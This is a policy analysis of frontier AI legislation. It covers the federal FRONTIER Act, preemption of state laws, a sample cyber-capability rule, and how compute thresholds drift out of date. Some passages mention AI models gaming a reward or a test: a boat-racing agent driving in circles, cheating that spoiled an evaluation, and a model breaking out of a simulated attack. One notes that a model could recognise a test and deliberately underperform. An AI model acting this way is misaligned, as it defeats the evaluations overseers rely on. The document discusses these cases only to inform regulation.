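Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill in the US House, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the "radical optionality" proposal, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had flaws, according to a statement from Trahan's office that Capitol Releases reproduces.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a verification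 organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

The federal proposal would close several gaps in the state laws. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising very little. A developer would have to report the theft of its model's weights even if nobody got hurt. A federal verifier would assess whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough, while an Illinois auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework.

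The oddest part of the bill is its definition of adequate safeguards, which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, although few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. A verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, which nobody can yet do with much confidence for a frontier model.

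Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite of the bill would expand incident reporting and add duties for AI that helps build new models. Trahan released a summary on November 19 but not the full text.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a broader outline on October 7. Under the outline, MeriTalk reports, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent audits would check that developers met federal safeguards before release. The outline also covers human oversight of AI in hiring, health care and credit, which the FRONTIER Act does not address.

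On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce these promises, though a company that breaks them may be embarrassed.

| Measure | Trigger | Risks | Duties | Enforcer | State law |
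|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Frontier models of some companies | No list reported | 30-day government review before release, on request | None; companies may decline | No preemption reported |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Catastrophic risk | Transparency and audits | Commerce Department, for the frontier part | Preempts some AI laws for three years |
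| FRONTIER Act, July | 10^26 operations; three tiers by revenue and spending | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Reports, audits, outside verification, emergency orders | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Preempts three subjects, with no end date |
| Trahan's rewrite, November | No change reported | Adds AI that builds AI | Wider incident reports; new disclosures and audits | No change reported | Preempts only weaker state laws |
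| Cantwell's framework, October | Systems capable of catastrophic harm; no number | Cyber, chemical and biological threats, loss of control; also jobs, health care and credit | NIST standards, continuous testing, audit before release | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House accord, September | Six signatories | No list reported | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None in law | None |

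None of the bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the FRONTIER Act and shows no action since the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. The bill expires with the current Congress in January 2027 and will then have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could return as its chair. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. But in June the two had argued that only a bipartisan law would last.

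A bill could fail even with a Democratic majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is more than the Democrats have. Incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

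### The dispute over preemption

Attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws deemed "onerous". Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

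The administration has also worked against particular bills. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's bill resembled California's SB 53. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but later died in the Senate.

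Industry groups argue that fifty sets of rules are costly and confusing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must preempt state law for this reason. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that (94%) is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't address catastrophic risk, so it is barely relevant to rules for a dozen frontier developers.

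The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets. States keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for children.

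The clause in the bill that the sponsors introduced in July covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no end date, while the draft's preemption provision would have lasted three years. At a panel in December, Fiefia criticized the three-year provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That complaint applies more strongly to the July bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) attributes the three-year provision to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft.

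The clause also covers more models than the federal duties that would replace state law. Those duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the US House of Representatives text preempts state rules about "an AI model" of any size. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and finds that it is very good at hacking. Federal law would not require the developer to report anything about the model, and no state could require it either.

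Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Her complaint is only partly right about the July bill. For the largest developers, the bill is stricter than any of the three state laws, with outside verification, emergency orders and fines of up to $1 million per day of violation. But people would lose protection from developers below the federal threshold, and from dangers that Congress was too slow to address.

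Trahan's rewrite would turn the ceiling into a floor by letting more protective state laws stand. Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer can depend on the company. A state might give developers 15 days to report an incident but apply the duty to every model above 10^25 operations. The 72-hour federal rule would be stricter for a model at 10^27, but only the state rule would cover a model at 5 × 10^25. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by stating that courts should compare the laws duty by duty and company by company.

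Industry would then face some variation between states. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the December panel that the goal is a harmonized national approach and that preemption is "not really an objective" in itself. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that states have less reason to add their own. Anthropic similarly would allow preemption only if the federal rules meet or exceed the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the specific functions those rules cover. It also says that following federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

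### A sample cyber rule

A legislator who wanted to act on the cyber evidence alone could write something like this invented rule.

1. *Harm.* This rule aims to prevent computer intrusions that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
2. *Trigger.* A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations shall have it attempt the agency's simulated attack thirty times. The duties below apply if the model completes the attack at least once.
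3. *Duty.* The developer shall isolate the model from the internet during tests, keep and review logs of its agents' actions, protect the weights from theft, and give full hacking ability only to security professionals whose identity it has checked.
4. *Proof.* Before the developer's staff or anyone else puts the model to ordinary use, an evaluator whom the agency selects shall repeat the attack with the safeguards on and publish the result.
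5. *Remedy.* If the model still completes the attack, the agency may ask a court to restrict its use until the developer fixes the safeguards. In an emergency, the agency may restrict it for 14 days first.

The numbers in the harm clause come from the FRONTIER Act. The simulated attack and the summer's break-ins support the idea that models can break into systems on their own. But no evidence yet links completing a 32-step exercise to damage on the scale the clause sets, so legislators would be choosing the figures by judgment.

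The trigger has the best support, because the British institute has shown that such a test can be run and that a model can complete it. Thirty attempts are much better than ten, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, but all thirty only about 4% of the time. The cheating that spoiled METR's measurement of Sol is also less of a problem here. If a model breaks out of the simulation to reach its goal, the agency should count that as a success, because the test is meant to measure the ability to break into systems. A model that recognizes the test and holds back could still escape the rule.

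Part of the duty clause is based on experience. The Medicare case is a reason to require log reviews, and Anthropic's badly configured tests are a reason to require isolation. A law that requires more hacking tests without isolation could cause some of the incidents it is meant to prevent. Lawmakers know much less about whether identity checks and refusals stop determined users. They also can't simply ban hacking ability, because defenders use it to find and repair flaws.

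METR's experience with OpenAI is a reason for the proof clause to let the agency choose the evaluator and to require publication. There are not yet enough qualified evaluators, and there is no test network with human defenders on duty. An agency could build such a network for far less than the damage specified in the harm clause, and the results would show whether the simulated attack exaggerates the danger, and by how much.

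No test establishes how long to restrict a useful product, or whether an official or a judge should decide. Those choices depend on how much legislators fear an attack and how much they fear the government.

### Objections to testing and blocking

Skeptics of licensing say it protects established companies from new rivals. Both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than models, which somewhat eases this concern, and the costliest duties fall on the biggest developers. A company that barely qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act might have only $17 million in annual revenue, but it must spend at least $333 million a year on AI. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost 12% of that company's revenue but only 0.6% of its AI spending.

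A shortage of verifiers could hurt newcomers more than fees would. If only three organizations are licensed to verify developers, a company that has just crossed the threshold may have to wait behind rivals with long-standing contracts. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers, and the first assessments come due only after a verifier with free capacity has been licensed. But a company that crosses the threshold later has only 90 days to hire a verifier.

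The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power worries people who imagine an administration they distrust using it, but the Act limits it. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. Congress receives a copy of the order within three days.

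Some of these protections are weaker than they appear. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and may ignore the advice. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. The Secretary must publish final orders but doesn't have to publish provisional ones, so a company could lose six weeks of sales without the public knowing why. The sample rule's 14-day limit would reduce this risk but leave less time to study a complicated danger.

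The usual reply is that officials can misuse vague powers more easily than defined ones. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who now pressures a company informally would have to produce a written finding. The act does less to prevent favoritism. A verifier who finds an imminent danger must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but nothing requires the Secretary to act against a politically friendly company. Anthropic's framework addresses this by requiring an agency to treat models of equal capability alike, and Congress could add a similar clause to the act.

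Testing at release also comes too late for a model that a company already uses internally. This objection has the strongest evidence behind it, because the Medicare break-in came from an internal test. The executive order's 30-day review before release would not have prevented the break-in. Cantwell's audit before release would not have either, unless the continuous testing she also wants begins much earlier. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use better, because large developers must send summaries of internal risk every three months, verifiers must assess internal use at the largest developers, and emergency orders can apply to it. But a verifier may report only every six months, and in that time a company could train a model, use it to build the next one and never release it. The sample rule therefore requires proof before a developer's own staff start using the model.

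## Keeping a rule working as the technology changes

A durable rule is one that keeps serving its purpose, even if officials amend it every year. The sample cyber rule contains a compute figure, a simulated attack and a number of attempts, and all three will become outdated. If legislators left the rule alone for twenty years, it would still be the law, but it could stop serving its purpose.

### When the measure stops tracking the danger

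*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a legal stand-in, such as training compute, fails and the rule no longer does what lawmakers wanted. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to score more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and sometimes catching fire.

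The article's closest parallel to a compute threshold is the American export control on supercomputers. In the 1990s, the government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. Officials raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000. It rose about 436-fold over the whole period, doubling about once a year on average.

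Six revisions in nine years is a good record for a government, but it wasn't enough. In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, though each machine in the cluster was below the threshold. After that, no threshold would have worked, because one low enough to cover the clusters would also have blocked sales of common office machines. The government kept measuring speed this way until 2006, and by the article's count the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

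A rule based on training compute can fail in two ways. The threshold can become too low as training runs grow, in which case officials can raise it. Developers can also find ways to get more capability without more training compute, and changing the threshold doesn't help with that. Officials who check only whether the number is right will miss this second problem.

Lawmakers can sometimes prohibit the conduct they are concerned about directly, without using a proxy for it. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, declares contracts and combinations in restraint of trade illegal, and courts still apply it. It is one of the most durable American economic laws and also one of the most generally worded, which counts against the claim that narrower rules last longer. Judges kept it current case by case, which took decades and often left companies unsure what was legal.

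General wording can also make a law far too broad. Read literally, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking statute, makes it a crime to use an employer's computer for personal reasons when company policy forbids it. Prosecutors charged several people under similar readings before courts narrowed the law.

### How five early laws and bills fared

AI laws are too new to have a comparable history, but governments have already delayed, replaced or rejected several of them. The broadest American example is Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It applied to simple systems as well as frontier models. According to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, Polis signed it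 "with reservations", warned of a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect.

At a special session in August 2025, the Colorado General Assembly couldn't agree on amendments to the Colorado AI Act, so it passed *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which moved the Act's starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis was worried about the cost to state and local governments as well as to businesses, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

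Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments that went with it. From January 1, 2027, a company that uses automated technology to materially influence one of these decisions must tell the person affected. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain within 30 days what part the technology played. The person can then ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

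Colorado's law still covers a very wide range of companies and systems. It applies to technology that processes personal data and computes a result that helps someone make a decision about a person. Exceptions include calculators, spell-checkers and advertising, so the law avoids the Texas bill's problem with job advertisements. Legislators made the law more targeted mainly by reducing its duties, though they also narrowed its coverage slightly.

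Cost and politics explain the change better than a lack of information does. Besides the lawsuit, Colorado faced an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws, and its attorney general had said he would not enforce the original act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The act's breadth probably contributed, because each additional kind of business it covered was another possible opponent. Legislators replaced the act before its main duties took effect, so they had heard what companies feared it would cost but could not find out the actual cost or whether it would have reduced discrimination.

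The duties in the European Union's AI Act for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation delayed them to December 2, 2027, and set a date of August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

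The law firm CMS blames the delay on late standards and guidance, and on the slow creation of national authorities. The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into procedures engineers can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to make sure companies had those standards before the duties began. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the original deadline, and some will probably wait longer before preparing for the next one.

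The Act's narrower duties, which cover general-purpose models including frontier ones, began on schedule in August 2025. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison between narrow and broad rules, because the same legislators passed both in one law. However, model providers had a code of practice to follow, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. Breadth may have caused the difference indirectly, because standards for hiring software, medical devices and policing take longer to write than one code for a few dozen model developers.

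California's SB 1047 would have covered a narrow group of developers but imposed heavy duties on them. They would have had to safeguard against catastrophe and be able to turn off models they controlled. The bill would also have covered versions of a large model on which another company had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

One of the two main reasons Governor Gavin Newsom gave for rejecting the bill in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was its size-based scope. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that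 he found the bill insufficiently broad and, in the next sentence, that he found it overly sweeping. These complaints are compatible because he thought size was a poor measure of danger, and a rule based on a poor measure can cover both too much and too little.

His other reason was that he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He still didn't want to wait for a disaster, and he agreed that California might need to act alone if Congress didn't act.

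A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue test for most duties, so it focuses more on large companies than the vetoed bill did. Like that bill, it applies regardless of where a system is used. His objection to regulating by size therefore can't have been decisive. The duties had changed much more than the scope, from building safeguards to mostly disclosing information.

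SB 53 also drew on the expert report that Newsom had requested. This is the best evidence in these cases that information helps lawmakers write a targeted rule. But the report didn't show that 10^26 was the right threshold, and a lighter bill had fewer powerful opponents anyway.

Utah's HB 286 shows that a narrow scope does not guarantee a bill's passage. It resembled SB 53 but also required child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. It died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Cost may have mattered to some senators, but the best-documented reason for its failure is political. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a June primary against a sitting Republican state senator with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

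| Law or bill | Breadth | What happened | Most likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Many companies and uses; open-ended duty of care | Legislators delayed it, then replaced it before it took effect | Cost and politics |
| EU high-risk duties | Many sectors; substantive duties | EU moved the stand-alone duties back by 16 months | Missing technical standards, slow national authorities |
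| California's SB 1047 | Few developers; substantive duties | Governor vetoed it | Disputed evidence, heavy duties, industry opposition |
| California's SB 53 | Few developers; mostly information duties | In force since January 2026 | Lighter duties, expert report |
| Utah's HB 286 | Few developers; mostly information duties, plus child protection | Died in the state senate | Politics |

Five cases are too few to show whether breadth caused a law to succeed or fail, especially since the measures also differ in purpose, in the strength of their duties and in who opposed them. It isn't even clear whether breadth helps or hurts. Both broad laws passed and then ran into trouble, while two of the three narrow bills never became law. The third, New York's RAISE Act, did become law, but legislators replaced most of its text before it took effect.

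SB 53 took effect only on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), so it has had little time to fail. It may also survive for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Companies rarely put much effort into fighting a law that costs them little, so a weak disclosure law could remain in force for decades even if people learn little from it.

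### What an eighteen-month delay does to a trigger

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every four months and the government takes eighteen months to revise a trigger based on it. In that time the measure doubles 4.5 times, growing by a factor of about 23.

If the trigger were set at the best model's score, by the time of the revision it would cover any model with more than a twenty-third of the best score at that point. If other developers improved at the same pace, it would cover everyone less than eighteen months behind the leader. Epoch AI expected open models that run on a personal computer to match the leading models within about a year. So about six months before the revision, a rule written for one or two companies could already cover models that people run at home.

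Lawmakers could set the trigger higher to allow for this. If they set it 23 times above the best model, the rule covers no models until the revision is due, even if a dangerous one appears in the meantime. If they set it about 4.8 times above, the rule covers no models for nine months, and the trigger is 4.8 times below the best model by the time the revision is due. Lawmakers can choose whether the rule is too narrow early or too broad later, but they can't remove the drift without revising the trigger sooner.

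| Time to revise | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Growing 4.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times | 9.9 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times | 21 times |

The last column uses Epoch's estimate of growth in the largest training runs. Because growth compounds, halving the delay cuts the drift by more than half. If the measure doubles every four months, it grows 4.8-fold during a nine-month revision, compared with 23-fold during an eighteen-month one.

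The European Union took about eight months to move its high-risk deadlines, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the final regulation in July 2026. Colorado took two years to replace its act, but the replacement bill went from introduction to signature in thirteen days, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Most of the two years went into reaching an agreement, so a faster legislative procedure would not have saved much time.

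A measure that is 23 times higher doesn't mean the danger is 23 times greater. A trigger that covers more models over time may still be right, depending on its purpose. If lawmakers wanted to watch only the few most capable models, a trigger that now covers fifty no longer does that. But if they wanted to cover any model that can break into a hospital's network, and the trigger identifies those models correctly, then it covers more models because more have become dangerous, and its purpose now requires a broad rule.

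An official can't tell these two situations apart without knowing what the trigger was for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating the purpose in the law itself, which would also help a judge interpret an unclear word. It concedes that there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. They also can't do much to correct a numerical threshold, since no court is likely to read "10^26" as "10^25" even if the lower figure would serve the purpose better.

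### Letting an agency change the definition

The quickest way to revise a trigger is usually to let an agency do it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, and add benchmarks and other indicators, as the technology develops. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. If the Commission acted promptly, the drift could stay within a factor of two or three. But dozens of models have crossed the threshold, and the Commission has not changed it.

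American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. They can sometimes skip steps, for example by issuing an "interim final rule" that takes effect immediately and collecting comments afterward.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. On October 17, 2023, the department announced a rule covering those too, and it took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The first correction had taken a year. Most agencies would be slower still, because they have to follow the usual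 rulemaking procedure, while American law largely exempts military and foreign affairs matters such as these export controls.

Courts also limit how far a federal agency can stretch an old statute to cover a new technology. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. The Court had already ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance.

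Suppose Congress passed a law about "frontier models" without defining the term, and an agency later decided that it included small reasoning models. A developer could challenge that decision in court, and under *Loper Bright* (2024) the judge would not have to defer to the agency. Congress can avoid much of this problem by delegating expressly, which *Loper Bright* still allows. For instance, the law could set a numerical threshold and say that the agency "may change this number by rule". Relying on an agency to reinterpret an outdated definition is much riskier than it was before 2024.

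Delegation is also open to political abuse. An official who can raise a threshold to spare harmless models can also raise it until it covers nobody, or lower it to burden a company the government dislikes. Congress could limit both abuses by setting a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and requiring published reasons for each change. The range would also go out of date, but much later than a single number would.

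### Reviews and expiry dates

California chose a weaker arrangement than delegation for SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology recommends to the legislature each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department considers international and federal standards and comments from interested parties, among other things, according to McGuireWoods (2025). This partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would not adapt. But the department can only recommend changes, so if it found in its first year that 10^26 was the wrong threshold, the threshold would stay the same until legislators passed another bill and the governor signed it.

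*The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. An annual review is especially likely to become routine because the agency can use last year's report as a draft. Legislators could make the review harder to ignore by requiring a vote on each recommendation. They could also specify some of the questions it must answer, such as how many models the law covers, which incidents involved models it doesn't cover, and whether compute still separates dangerous models from safe ones.

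Reviewers need data to answer those questions. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that lawmakers should build institutions that can generate and implement rules, in addition to writing rules themselves. One of her examples is registration of frontier models. A register would let reviewers count the covered models instead of estimating their number, but it would provide little information about unregistered models below the threshold, where a poorly specified rule is most likely to miss something.

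A sunset clause, which ends a law or part of it on a set date, puts more pressure on legislators than a review does, because the provision expires if they do nothing. This suits a restriction adopted on thin evidence, since somebody has to justify keeping it. It works badly where the legislature is slow or divided. A useful law could expire while legislators are occupied with other disputes, and its opponents would only have to block one renewal vote. Legislators can also renew a law without examining it, in which case the sunset achieves nothing.

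A sunset clause in Colorado's new law shows how much the details matter. Until January 1, 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. The law becomes stricter when that subsection expires. But the same subsection also requires the attorney general to report to legislators every January, starting in 2028, on lawsuits and on how often companies fixed their violations, so the reports would end too, after only two. Legislators could easily have kept the reports while ending the grace period, and may not have noticed that they were ending both.

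### Duties that begin with a capability, and borrowed standards

In an if-then rule, such as the sample cyber rule, a duty begins when a named capability appears. The delay can be very short because no legislature has to meet first.

Such a duty can still take effect too late because it depends on a test. Researchers may discredit the test, or a model may detect it and perform below its ability. The test can also become unrealistic. If companies fix weaknesses in their real networks that the simulated one still has, a model could complete the simulated attack in 2030 and be harmless against real targets. Another model might fail the test but be very good at a kind of attack that nobody had thought of in 2026. An agency would need to replace the test regularly, so a capability trigger reduces the need for revision but doesn't remove it.

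A statute can leave technical details to a standard, such as one from an engineering body. Legislators then don't have to decide how to measure a model's resistance to attack, and engineers can update the method as they learn. The European delay shows one risk of this approach, that the legal duty may be ready before the standard. Legislators can make the duty take effect only when the standard is published, but then whoever is writing it, including the companies it will bind, can postpone the law by working slowly. A fallback helps. The law could, for example, require companies to follow their own published method until a common one exists.

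Even when a standard is ready on time, the regulation that uses it can fall out of date. American federal regulations can incorporate only a particular edition of an outside standard, so an agency has to act again to adopt a new one. Letting the newest edition apply automatically would avoid this, but a private body could then change people's legal duties without any official's approval. This is more worrying because large companies can afford to send more experts to the committees that write standards.

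Frequent revision makes it harder for developers to plan. A developer that plans a training run a year ahead needs to know which rules will apply when the run finishes, and if the definition changes every few months, it may spend more on lawyers than on safety. Some parts of a rule need changing much more often than others. In the sample cyber rule, Congress could keep the harm clause and the duties in the statute, where they are hard to change. It could let the agency adjust the compute figure within a fixed range and require the agency to replace the simulated attack every year, with six months' notice to developers. If the agency missed the deadline, the old simulation would stay in force, so officials could not disable the rule by doing nothing.
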